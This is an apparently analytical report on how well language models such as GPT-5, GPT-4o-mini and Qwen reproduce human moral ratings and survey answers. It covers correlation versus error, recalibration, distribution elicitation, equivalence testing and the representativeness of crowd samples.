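Over all 144 scenarios, the correlations range from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5. GPT-5 would rank first on correlation alone, but its mean squared error is 1.00, compared with 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba. These correspond to typical errors of 1.0 and 0.75 rating points.

The average level explains almost none of this. The square of the mean difference makes up 9% of GPT-3.5's error on the original scenarios and 4% or less of every other error in the table. The rest comes from the spread of the ratings and from imperfect correlation. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the spread, because the variance of the differences between model and people depends on only three things:

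variance of differences = s² × (k² − 2rk + 1)

Dillion and colleagues don't report the standard deviation of the human item means. But the 30 scenarios in Schröder and colleagues' data also come from the 2023 study, and their human means have a standard deviation of about 2.9. If that figure also holds for the 72 original scenarios, the standard deviation of GPT-3.5's ratings was about 30% larger than that of the human means, GPT-4o-mini's about 28% larger and GPT-5's about 24% larger. Qwen's was close to the human figure.

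Each equation also has a second solution, in which the model's ratings are less spread out than people's. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratings that Schröder and colleagues published rule this out, since they are 31% more spread out than people's. That is close to the estimate of 28%, which suggests that the method works. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, the solution with the wider spread is only the more likely one, because every OpenAI model with published ratings of such scenarios has given ratings more spread out than people's.

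On this estimate, a little over half of GPT-5's squared error on the original scenarios comes from excess spread, which a recalibration line would remove. Its error would fall from 0.90 to about 0.33. Qwen's would fall only from 0.53 to about 0.50, because there is little to correct. So GPT-5 is the better choice for researchers with enough human ratings to fit a line, and Qwen is better for those who will use the model's ratings unadjusted.

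### Why the tests for bias found so little

Dillion and colleagues also tested whether each model's ratings were too high or too low on average. They found a significant difference only for GPT-3.5 on the original scenarios, and none for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 or Qwen on either set. They suggested that newer models may over- or underestimate moral judgments less systematically.

The test can't support that conclusion. It was a paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error:

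t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

With two judges, this test is equivalent to the F-test for bias, so it also misses errors that go in opposite directions on good and bad acts. Those errors increase the standard deviation in the denominator, so a model with larger errors of this kind is even less likely to fail.

GPT-4o-mini passed the test in the 2026 paper, although Schröder and colleagues' data show both errors in its ratings of 30 of the 2023 scenarios. GPT-5 passed the same test with a mean difference of 0.00, but it could still be making slightly smaller versions of the same two errors, and its mean squared error of 0.90 suggests that it is.

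Reversing the sign of the difference for every act that people rated below zero would fix the test, because a positive number would then always mean the model was more extreme than people. On the 30 scenarios, the adjusted differences average 0.89 points, with t above 10. Testing good and bad acts separately would also work. Both analyses require only the item means.

Dillion and colleagues also tested whether the absolute gaps between model and human ratings were larger than zero, and they were for all four models. But an absolute gap can't be negative, so almost any two sets of ratings will differ by this test. Even two random halves of the human sample did, and the researchers rightly gave the result little weight.

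### Family values in 32 countries

Survey questions about family life are a harder test than everyday moral scenarios. Dillion and colleagues took 38 of them from the International Social Survey Programme and mainly analyzed the 36 with a fixed list of answers, such as a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to estimate the average answer in each of 32 countries and across all the countries together.

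| Model | Averages | r | Slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | By country | .60 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | By country | .50 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | All countries | .68 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | All countries | .52 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

GPT-4.1 has the higher correlation both times, and Llama has the lower error. The slopes explain why, and the errors show that the human averages were the outcome variable. Both models were compared with the same human averages, so both rows of a pair must imply the same human standard deviation. If the human averages are the outcome, the formula for the variance of the differences gives 0.65 from GPT-4.1's country figures and 0.63 from Llama's. If the predictions are the outcome, it gives 0.79 and 0.51, which are too far apart to be the same standard deviation.

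GPT-4.1's country estimates were about 22% more spread out than the human averages, while Llama's were about 19% less spread out. Both models were close to people in overall level, with GPT-4.1 averaging 2.94 and Llama 2.83, compared with 2.86 for people.

With correlations this low, too much spread in a model's estimates adds considerable error. Giving the overall human average, 2.86, as the answer to every question in every country would produce a mean squared error of about 0.41, the variance of the human averages. Llama's error of 0.34 is lower than that, but GPT-4.1's 0.43 is slightly higher. GPT-4.1's estimates still contain more information than Llama's. After recalibration, its error would fall to about 0.26, and Llama's to about 0.31.

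A higher correlation can also come with a larger error when countries are compared. GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with people's answers at .66 in Denmark and .57 in South Africa, but its mean squared error was 0.59 in Denmark and 0.31 in South Africa. Its error was lowest in the United States (0.25) and highest in Japan (0.84).

Dillion and colleagues then gave Llama the demographic details of 500 respondents from each country and had it answer as each of them. Llama's answers averaged 2.64, compared with 2.86 for the respondents, and the mean squared error was 1.84. If people's answers are also the outcome variable in this regression, their variance was about 1.6. In that case, predicting the respondents' overall average for everyone would have produced a smaller error than simulating each person.

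Averaging over countries can hide errors in level, just as averaging over good and bad acts can. In *AI cares about individual rights in the West*, an Arabic newspaper article about their study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Zewail and Figueroa describe comparing language models with more than 90,000 people in 48 countries. In 2024 they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to fill in a questionnaire on six moral values (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) as an average citizen of each country. The models overestimated people's overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in many others, including Morocco and Nigeria.

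### The Moral Machine

A different kind of study measures how strongly people and models prefer one outcome to another. The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave dilemmas of this type to 52 models. The model had to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2" for each dilemma, and most models answered either 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas.

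The dilemmas vary nine features at random, including whether the potential victims are humans or pets, how many there are, and whether they are crossing legally. The analysis estimates an average marginal component effect for each feature. For humans against pets, this is the probability that the judge spares the humans minus the probability that it spares the pets. An effect of 0.6 means the judge spares the humans about 80% of the time, and 1 means it always does. The effect's sign shows the direction of the preference, and its size shows the strength.

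GPT-4 shares most human preferences but holds them more strongly:

| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| People crossing legally | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit people over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

In the first five rows, GPT-4's effect is at least 0.3 larger than people's. If "above 0.9" counts as 0.9, the two columns correlate at 0.99 over those rows, so a correlation would not have shown the paper's main finding about GPT-4. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto instead measured agreement by the Euclidean distance between a model's nine effects and people's. This distance grows whenever a preference is too strong, too weak or reversed.

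As with the ratings, models can exaggerate an effect because their answers vary too little. An effect of 0.6 for people can mean that most people always spare the humans and a minority doesn't. A model that gives the same verdict every time has no such minority, so its effect will be close to 1 or −1.

Some models did not exaggerate human preferences. Later GPT-3.5 versions had almost no preference for the young over the old, compared with an effect of 0.5 in people, and their preference for humans over pets was only 0.2. One update moved Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from strongly favoring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favoring pedestrians (0.7). Among open-source models, larger ones were closer to people's preferences, but updates did not reliably bring a model closer.

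Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings of this kind were unreliable because the way a study presents its options confounds them. This is a serious problem for the small effects and for models whose results flipped between versions, but it is less likely to explain GPT-4's exaggerated preferences. If a model simply favored whichever option came first, and the humans appeared equally often in each position, its estimated effects would shrink toward zero instead of growing toward 1.

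### Why repeated answers are not a sample of people

On nearly all of the 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers varied far less than people's. The review *Using large language models to facilitate academic work in the psychological sciences* cites an earlier, similar finding by Park and colleagues, who called it the "correct answer" effect. Models answered questions about politics, economic preferences and moral philosophy with little or no variation, as if each had a right answer.

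Asking a model the same question many times does not necessarily reproduce the spread of human ratings. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely next words, but the probabilities of those words describe how the text is likely to continue after one particular prompt, not what share of people would give each rating. If training has made −4 by far the most likely continuation, the model will answer −4 nearly every time, no matter how much people disagree.

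Running the model more often doesn't help. Five hundred runs estimate the model's own average very precisely, much as asking one person 500 times would precisely estimate that person's opinion. Treating the runs as participants could also make a tiny difference between two prompts look highly significant, because a standard deviation of 0.1 across 500 runs gives a standard error below 0.005.

Ratings from separate model calls also lack the correlations between items found in a sample of people. Someone who is lenient about one bad act is often lenient about others, but separate calls have no shared participant to link their ratings. Even if a higher temperature gave the right standard deviation for every item, the simulated data could not show which judgments go together, and psychologists often collect ratings to learn this.

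Telling the model to act as a random member of the public doesn't reproduce the human distribution either. Dillion and colleagues' survey prompt described the real sample, including its size and country, and asked for the answer of "one randomly selected participant". The distribution of 500 such answers per question was further from the human one than that of any other method they tried.

Two studies of dilemmas show the same uniformity in choices instead of ratings. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites an experiment in which bilingual students could stop a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it, divert it with a switch or do nothing. About 39% did nothing, 34% used the switch and 27% pushed the man. Asked the same question, the paper's two models, ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet, both chose the switch, the students' second most common answer. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer,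 2026), a Penn State University news article, reports on a study in which leading models decided which of several patients should receive a donated kidney. The models weighed the patients' attributes differently from people and showed little of the indecision that people express when a case has no clear answer.

### Asking for the whole distribution

Dillion and colleagues tested their proposal of asking the model to describe people's disagreement. They compared five methods on the 144 scenarios:

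- Repeated sampling collected 500 separate ratings of each scenario at a temperature of 1.
- Proportions asked for the share of people who would choose each of the nine ratings.
- Mean and standard deviation asked for those two numbers and drew ratings from a bell curve with its ends cut off at −4 and 4.
- Expanded moments also asked how lopsided the ratings would be, how heavy their tails were and whether they had two peaks.
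- The hybrid method averaged the distributions from the proportions method and the mean and standard deviation method.

The paper uses three measures of the distance between two distributions. Total variation distance is the share of ratings that would have to change for one distribution to become the other. Earth mover's distance also takes into account how far those ratings would have to move, in scale points. Jensen-Shannon distance resembles total variation but gives more weight to differences where one distribution's share of ratings is close to zero.

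Total variation distance and earth mover's distance can score the same models differently. If half of the participants rate an act −4, 30% rate it −2 and 20% rate it 0, a model that always answers −4 matches half of them, so its total variation distance is 0.5. A model that always answers −3 matches nobody, so its total variation distance is 1. But the earth mover's distance is 1.4 for both models, because −3 is one point farther than −4 from half of the ratings and one point closer to the other half. A study that reports only one distance can therefore give a model a good score for matching the most common rating, or for being close to all the ratings, without showing which.

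Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Method | Total variation | Earth mover's | Jensen-Shannon | Usable results out of 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.53 | 576 |
| Proportions | 0.42 | 1.32 | 0.37 | 511 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 560 |
| Expanded moments | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 567 |
| Hybrid | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 569 |

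Asking for a mean and a standard deviation did best overall, and the more detailed expanded version did worse. The best method also depended on the model. GPT-5 did equally well with proportions and the hybrid method (0.27 and 0.61 on the first two measures). With GPT-3.5, proportions had a larger earth mover's distance than repeated sampling, 1.61 against 1.43. Qwen's mean ratings were the most accurate of the four models, but it described disagreement poorly. Its proportions were usable for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and were poor even for those.

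The gain was larger on the survey questions. For the averages over all countries, GPT-4.1's total variation distance fell from 0.52 with repeated sampling to 0.13 when it was asked for proportions, and Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.24. Simulating individual respondents from their demographic details gave Llama a distance of 0.37, between its results for the other two methods. The survey data appeared in August 2025, after both models' training had ended, so the models can't have memorized them. But their training data may have included results from some of the four earlier editions of the survey's module on family life.

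Some of the improvement on the scenarios may have little to do with the models' knowledge of human disagreement. Repeated sampling asked the model for its own rating, whereas the other methods asked about a sample of people, so they differ in the question as well as the format. The mean and standard deviation method also shifts the average rating, because it cuts off the bell curve at the end of the scale. If a model predicts a mean of −3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, cutting the curve off at −4 raises the average to about −2.6. This moves ratings of extreme acts toward the middle, which is the correction that most of these models need, and it may explain part of the method's success.

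Earth mover's distance is particularly sensitive to such shifts because it can never be smaller than the gap between the two means. A judge that always gave the exact human mean would also score badly, because its ratings would have no spread. People's ratings of these scenarios had an average standard deviation of about 1.35, so if they were roughly normal, that judge's distance would be about 1.1. GPT-5's distance was about the same with repeated sampling (1.10) and a little over half as large with its best methods (0.61).

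The models' estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the actual human figures at .32 for GPT-3.5, .35 for GPT-4o-mini and .53 for GPT-5. Like the correlations for the means, these don't show whether the estimates were too large or too small. The standard deviation of people's ratings also differed between samples. On the same 30 original scenarios, it was about 1.6 in Schröder and colleagues' sample and 1.30 in the sample that Dillion and colleagues collected, so an estimate that matched one sample exactly would be off for the other.

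A model's confidence in a rating is not a reliable sign that the rating is close to people's. Dillion and colleagues had the three GPT models rate their confidence from 1 to 7 after each scenario. GPT-3.5's errors were somewhat smaller when it reported more confidence (r = −.21), GPT-4o-mini's were larger (r = .20), and GPT-5's were unrelated to its confidence (r = −.02). All three reported less confidence on scenarios where people disagreed more, so low confidence is a sign that an act is contested.

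## Whether a gap on a rating scale matters

GPT-4o-mini rates bad acts about a point lower than people do. A researcher could accept that figure and still doubt that it matters, because the model might agree with people about how bad the acts are and simply write down larger numbers. The case for ignoring such gaps goes as follows:

1. A rating scale has no natural unit. A standard fixes the length of a meter, but nothing fixes how much wrongness one point represents.
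2. People and groups use scales differently, so one person's −2 can express the same judgment as another's −3.
3. The moral content of a set of ratings therefore lies only in the order of the acts and the relative distances between them.

A Pearson correlation depends only on order and relative distance. If those are all that matter in moral ratings, an r of .99 between model and human ratings means near-perfect agreement, and the gaps in level and spread reflect only different ways of using the scale.

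### Are the steps equal?

The lack of a natural unit, taken strictly, is also a problem for r. If one point can represent any amount of wrongness, the step from −4 to −3 may be ten times as large as the step from 0 to 1, so relative distances mean no more than levels do. Researchers could then compare only the order of the acts, using a rank correlation. Defending r requires assuming that the steps are about equal, even if nobody knows how large they are.

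There is fairly good evidence that the steps on a rating scale are roughly equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ran experiments on how people use response scales and found that the steps were only slightly uneven. They then reanalyzed 73 economics papers on well-being. About a quarter of the results could change sign if the steps were spaced in a way that the experiments made plausible. When they allowed any spacing that preserved the order, the share rose to about 60%.

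The relative sizes of effects were less robust than their signs. For example, the amount of income that would offset the effect of unemployment varied substantially even under plausible spacings between scale points. Results were similar for 16 papers on topics such as social trust and risk aversion. If moral ratings follow the same pattern, treating them as numbers is reasonable, but the relative distances between them are less secure than the argument for ignoring gaps requires.

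### Habits of scale use

People use rating scales differently. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked about 3,350 paid online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate things on a slider from 0 to 100. Some questions, such as how dark a circle was, should have had the same answer for everyone, so differences in the answers showed how people used the slider. Each person's answers were roughly a shifted and stretched version of everyone else's. These habits were fairly stable, with roughly half of the variation in shift and nearly 90% of the variation in stretch persisting about seven weeks later.

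Since r ignores exactly these two differences, the finding supports the argument. But Benjamin and colleagues also object to standardizing each person's answers to remove such habits. Someone who gives low numbers to everything may do so out of habit or may really be less happy, and standardizing erases the difference in either case. Calculating r standardizes the ratings in the same way, so r can't distinguish a harsh judge from one who just prefers low numbers.

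Researchers can measure scale use separately. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. In a survey on political influence, respondents rate how much say they and several invented people have in government. One of these people, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote and suffers in silence. Everyone reads the same description, so differences in the ratings of Moses reveal differences in scale use, which the researchers then remove from the self-ratings. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* cites a case in which citizens of a non-democratic state rated their influence higher than citizens of a democracy did, a result that proved spurious after correction.

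The method assumes that everyone sees Moses's situation in the same way. For moral ratings, the vignette would be an act, and the method would assume that people and the model find it equally wrong, which is what the researcher wants to test. Calibration questions without moral content avoid this problem. For example, people and a model could rate how cold or hot a list of temperatures is, from −4 to 4. If the model's temperature ratings were also 30% too spread out, its extreme moral ratings would be more likely to reflect a habit of using the scale that way. The check would be incomplete, because Benjamin and colleagues attribute only about three fifths of the variation in scale use to habits that carry over between kinds of question.

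The published ratings show that a habit of scale use can't fully explain the gap. Such a habit gives equal judgments equal numbers, whatever the topic. People gave almost the same rating to missing the start of a concert to jump-start a colleague's car (2.90) and to telling a shopkeeper he had given too much change (2.85), but GPT-4o-mini rated them 2.96 and 3.85. That difference is too large to be sampling error, and shifting or stretching the whole scale would not produce it.

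Rating habits are a more serious worry when comparing countries. GPT-4.1's squared error on the family-values questions was more than three times as large for Japan as for the United States, and part of that difference could come from how people in the two countries use a five-point scale.

### What the labels fix

On the scale from −4 to 4, 0 means morally neutral, so the sign of a rating shows whether an act was judged good or wrong. GPT-4o-mini rated campaigning for rightfully convicted prisoners as good, while people rated it as wrong. A habit of using large numbers can't explain that difference, because stretching ratings away from 0 doesn't change their sign. Shifting them all up or down can change it, so a difference in level near the middle of the scale is a moral difference, even if a difference in spread might not be.

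The labels at the ends are vaguer, since two people may imagine different acts when they read "extremely unethical". King and colleagues think such labels help but are often insufficient. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which respondents first form a judgment and then match it to a point on the scale. Concrete descriptions of behavior make the answers more consistent than abstract labels do. The example ratings in GPT-4o-mini's prompt included concrete descriptions, so habit is a less likely explanation for its harsher ratings. A uniform stretch around neutral could still account for some of the extra spread.

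Moral disagreement is another reason not to call a gap an error. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. The paper objects that there is often no single correct answer when reasonable people disagree, which is a good reason not to treat the human average as the moral truth. But a gap still matters to a psychologist who wants to predict that average, and it makes the claim that a model judges as people do false, whether or not the human ratings are correct.

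### The noise floor

Even a perfect model would not match the human ratings exactly, because researchers ask only a sample of people. Dillion and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by splitting their human sample into random halves 1,000 times. On average, the two halves' item means differed by 0.23 points.

This noise floor helps show how large a gap is. If the differences between halves are roughly normal, an average of 0.23 corresponds to a root mean squared difference of about 0.29. The four models' errors in the same units range from 0.75 for Qwen-3-32B to 1.39 for GPT-3.5, or 2.6 to 4.8 times the noise floor.

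This comparison favors the models because the gap between the two halves is about twice the error in the full sample's averages. Each half contains only half of the raters, and both halves are noisy. A model that gave the exact average ratings of the population the researchers sampled from would miss the sample's averages by only about 0.12 points.

The noise floor can't determine which gaps matter, because it depends on sample size. Four times as many raters would halve it, but a quarter-point gap would be no more important than before.

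### Testing for agreement

A researcher also needs a smallest difference of interest, the smallest gap that would change how they use the ratings. An ordinary significance test doesn't use one. It can only reject the hypothesis that the true difference is exactly zero, and a non-significant result may mean only that the study was too small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

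Equivalence testing comes from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. It starts from the hypothesis that the true difference is at least as large as the smallest difference of interest, d, in one direction or the other. Two one-sided tests try to reject it:

t₁ = (mean difference + d) / standard error

t₂ = (mean difference − d) / standard error

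The two sets of ratings count as equivalent if t₁ is significantly above zero and t₂ is significantly below zero. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference must lie entirely between −d and d.

In one of Lakens's examples, a study had reported that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments of others harsher. In a replication, the two groups' averages were 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. The replicators set d at 0.384 points, the effect the original study would have had a one-in-three chance of detecting, and could reject any larger effect. This rule makes sense for a replication, but in a comparison of model and human ratings, d should depend on how the researcher will use the ratings.

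With d set at half a point, all four possible results occur among the confidence intervals that Dillion and colleagues published. The 90% intervals were calculated for this report from their 95% intervals.

| Model and items | Mean difference | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Equivalent within half a point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original scenarios | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.19 | No | Yes |
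| GPT-4.1, family values by country | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3.5, original scenarios | −0.38 | −0.61 to −0.15 | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten scenarios | −0.26 | −0.55 to 0.03 | No | No |

(Most of the family-values scales are shorter than the one for the scenarios, so half a point is a larger share of them.)

GPT-3.5's ratings of the rewritten scenarios did not differ significantly in level from human ratings, but this does not show agreement, because the data are compatible both with no difference and with ratings more than half a point too harsh. GPT-4.1's difference is tiny, but it is statistically significant because the test used 1,151 pairs of averages.

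An equivalence test on the mean difference can still miss errors with opposite signs because they cancel out. Over all 30 of Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios, GPT-4o-mini passes with a margin of half a point, as the interval for its mean difference from human ratings is −0.46 to 0.16. It fails on the immoral acts, where the interval is −1.30 to −0.93, and on the moral acts, where it is 0.49 to 0.89. Isager's *TST Tutorial* describes three-sided testing, which also tests whether a difference is significantly larger than the smallest difference of interest. By that test, the model is more than half a point too harsh on the immoral acts, while the result for the moral acts is undecided.

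### Matching the statistic to the use

A psychologist who has written 200 stories and wants to drop the 20 most confusing needs only their order, so a high correlation with human ratings is enough. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find a scenario correlated at .81 with people's ratings, compared with .46 for GPT-4o-mini and .31 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 could do this job even if all its predictions were too low. If the psychologist instead dropped every story above a fixed score, a consistent gap between predicted and human ratings would change how many stories remained.

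Suppose a researcher uses model ratings of an accidental harm and a deliberate one to decide how many participants to recruit. A constant offset between model and human ratings cancels when the researcher subtracts one rating from the other, but an error in spread does not. With a calibration slope of 0.76, a true difference of 1 point would appear as about 1.3 points. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the researcher would recruit only about 58% of the participants needed.

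The slope must come from pairs of stories like those in the planned experiment, because the line fitted to Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios did not hold for the reworded versions.

The level of the ratings matters for counting condemned acts and for claiming shared values. If an average rating of −3 or lower counts as strong condemnation, five of the 14 immoral acts are strongly condemned in the human ratings and all 14 in GPT-4o-mini's. With a cutoff of 0, all 14 would count as condemned in both sets of ratings, so the importance of the gap also depends on the cutoff.

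A gap also matters when someone claims that a model shares a public's values. People rated copying a classmate's exam answers −2.24, and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.80, almost as low as the scale allows. The model's rating matches people's on whether cheating is wrong, but not on how wrong it is.

When a model replaces participants in an experiment, the level, slope and within-item spread of its ratings all matter, because the researcher will analyze them as if they came from people. For example, an experiment might have 50 participants rate whipping a pony and another 50 rate closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor. People's averages for these acts are −1.96 and −2.36, and individual ratings vary so much that a difference of 0.40 would give a t of only about 1.1 to 1.4, which is not significant. GPT-4o-mini's averages are −3.58 and −3.47, so unlike people, it rates whipping the pony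 as worse. Its answers vary so little that 50 runs per item would give a t above 2, and the simulated experiment would find a significant difference in the wrong direction.

Correcting the level alone may not be enough. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports a test on surveys of demographic subgroups. Using one subgroup's real answers to correct the level of answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reduced the error on the other subgroups from 6.08 to 5.62 points. Using the national figures for every subgroup, without the model's answers, gave a lower error of 4.85 points.

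### What a complete report would contain

The most useful thing a study can publish, as Schröder and colleagues did, is a table of every item with its mean and standard deviation, for people and for the model. Readers can then calculate nearly all the other statistics themselves, including those for a use that the researchers didn't have in mind. A complete report would also include:

- the exact question and scale labels that people and the model saw, any example ratings in the prompt, the model version and the number of runs;
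- the number of raters per item and the noise floor;
- r and the typical error in scale points, for all items and for good and bad acts separately;
- the mean difference for each of those groups, with its confidence interval and a smallest difference of interest that the researchers chose, and justified, before collecting the data;
- the calibration slope and intercept, with human ratings as the outcome;
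- how the researchers recruited the human raters, and which population they are supposed to represent.

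## Crowd samples and population samples as the human reference

Studies that compare a model's ratings of moral scenarios with human ratings usually use crowd samples, made up of people who signed up to an online platform. Agreement with a crowd is evidence of agreement with the public only if the crowd's ratings resemble the public's, and a high correlation between model and crowd does not show that resemblance.

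### One correlation, several populations

Suppose a survey of the whole US population gave every act a mean half a point lower than the crowd's, because the public is a little more severe than people on survey platforms. Subtracting a constant from one list of ratings leaves r unchanged, so the model would correlate with the population exactly as it does with the crowd. (The intraclass correlation would hardly change either on a set that runs from very good acts to very bad ones.)

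A model that matches the crowd's average rating would then miss the population's. After recalibration to the crowd that Schröder and colleagues recruited, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the 30 scenarios have the same average as that crowd's and a typical error of 0.39 points. Compared with the more severe population, the same ratings would be half a point too lenient on average, with a typical error of 0.63 points. The correlation would be .991 in both comparisons. A researcher who relied on the crowd's own ratings, with −3 as the cutoff for strong condemnation, would count only five of the 14 immoral acts, while nine would qualify in the population.

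A population could also differ from the crowd in spread. The next table compares GPT-4o-mini's original ratings with four possible populations, each built from the crowd's item means.

| The population's ratings, relative to the crowd's | r | Mean difference (model minus people) | Calibration slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | .991 | −0.15 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Half a point more severe on every act | .991 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 1.10 |
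| Half a point farther from neutral on every act | .993 | −0.18 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Half a point closer to neutral on every act | .987 | −0.12 | 0.63 | 2.14 |

If the public rated good acts half a point better and bad acts half a point worse than the crowd did, nearly two thirds of the model's squared error would disappear, because much of the model's apparent exaggeration would be due to the crowd's milder ratings. If the public's ratings were half a point closer to neutral than the crowd's, the squared error would more than double. In all these cases, the model's ratings would still correlate with the public's at .987 to .993, and the crowd's would correlate with the public's at above .999. So even a study showing that crowd and population ratings correlate almost perfectly would not establish how large the model's error is.

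Such differences could arise because people choose whether to join a platform and because some answer carelessly. If one participant in ten clicked at random, item means would be about 10% too close to 0.

### How far the correlation itself can move

A difference between crowd and population that varies from act to act can change r as well. Two correlations limit the change: r₁ between the model and the crowd, and r₂ between the crowd and the population. The correlation between the model and the population must lie within

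r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The formula comes from geometry. A list of standard scores for 30 acts can be drawn as an arrow in 30-dimensional space, and the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If r₁ is .95, the model's arrow is about 18 degrees from the crowd's. If r₂ is .98, the population's arrow is about 11 degrees from the crowd's. The angle between the model's and the population's arrows is then between about 7 degrees (the difference) and about 30 degrees (the sum), so their correlation is between about .87 and .99.

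| Model with crowd (r₁) | Crowd with population (r₂) | Lowest possible r, model with population | Highest possible r |
|---|---|---|---|
| .99 | .98 | .94 | 1.00 |
| .95 | .98 | .87 | .99 |
| .95 | .90 | .72 | .99 |
| .56 | .90 | .14 | .87 |

The correlation between the model and the population is r₁r₂, the middle of the range, when the model's departures from the crowd are unrelated to the population's. A departure is the part of a rating that a straight-line prediction from the crowd's ratings misses. The correlation is higher if the model and the population tend to depart from the crowd in the same direction, and lower if in opposite directions.

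Comparing a language model with a crowd sample can make the model look closer to the public than it is. Dillion and colleagues' 2023 paper cited research showing that GPT models overrepresent the views of liberal, higher-income and highly educated people, and that most models poorly capture the views of people over 65 and the highly religious. If a platform's users lean the same way as the model, but less far, the crowd lies between the model and the public.

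The range is narrow when both correlations are high, as they usually are for sets that mix good and bad acts, but it is wide for acts of similar severity. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with the crowd on the 14 immoral acts is .56, the value of r₁ in the table's last row. An r₂ of .90 is also realistic for those acts because their means are so close together. Sampling error alone should lower the correlation between two separate samples of 187 people from the same population to about .91.

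### Who rated the scenarios in the 2023 study

The 2023 paper by Dillion and colleagues lists the five sources of its 464 scenarios but does not describe how those sources recruited their raters. At least three of the five did not use a probability sample of Americans.

Mickelberg and colleagues call their 400 Prolific participants a convenience sample. The participants included 205 women, had an average age of 34 and received about two dollars each. The Moral Foundations Vignettes are short descriptions of moral violations. Their developers recruited raters aged 18 to 40 from an online panel run by the survey company Qualtrics, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. About 30 people rated each vignette.

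The raters in the third set were more varied but not more representative of Americans. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) ran seven experiments with 3,301 online participants and urban residents of 55 nationalities, and found that people judge a transgression less severely after repeatedly reading the same description of it. This suggests another reason crowd ratings could be too mild, since regular participants in online studies may read the same published scenarios more than once. It would take a separate test to find out whether the effect lasts from one study to the next.

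One of the remaining two sets comes from *Off-Duty Deviance in the Eye of the Beholder* (2020), by Cook and Kuhn, which examined how fair it is to fire employees for things they did outside work, after an initial study had validated examples of such behavior. The other, by Grizzard and colleagues, comes from research on how audiences judge the morality of characters.

None of this was a flaw in the original studies. The vignettes' developers, for example, chose their age limit partly to match earlier brain-imaging studies. Researchers choosing experimental materials usually need to know only that one act is worse than another. The averages became a standard for human morality only when researchers compared models with them.

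Pooling the five sets also mixes five groups of raters. If one group were half a point more severe than the others, all of its items would be rated half a point too low, and this would enter the correlation as a difference between acts. With a fifth of the items affected and a spread like that of the 30 scenarios, this would lower a correlation of .95 only to about .948.

### Later samples and the word "representative"

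Later studies used larger or better-balanced samples, and only the family-values survey used a probability sample.

| Ratings | Raters | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Mickelberg and colleagues, 160 statements | 400 US users of Prolific, average age 34 | Convenience sample |
| Moral Foundations Vignettes | 616 members of a Qualtrics panel, average age 32 to 35 in the three waves | Ages 18 to 40, ideology balanced |
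| Schröder and colleagues, 30 scenarios in two versions | 374 US users of Prolific, average age 40 | Passed an attention check |
| Dillion and colleagues (2026), 144 scenarios | 727 users of Connect, average age 43 | Matched to the US on ethnicity, gender and age |
| International Social Survey Programme, family values | At least 1,000 adults in each of 32 countries | Probability sample in each country |

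Dillion and colleagues recruited participants through Connect, an online platform, so the moral scenario data they call "nationally representative" are only sure to represent the public on the three traits they matched. Matching ensures that the sample contains the right share of, for example, women in their sixties, but those who joined Connect may judge cheating or disloyalty differently from other women of that age. Participants' education, religion and politics could also differ from the public's.

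A simple identity shows how large the resulting error can be:

crowd average − population average = (share who would not join) × (joiners' average − everyone else's average)

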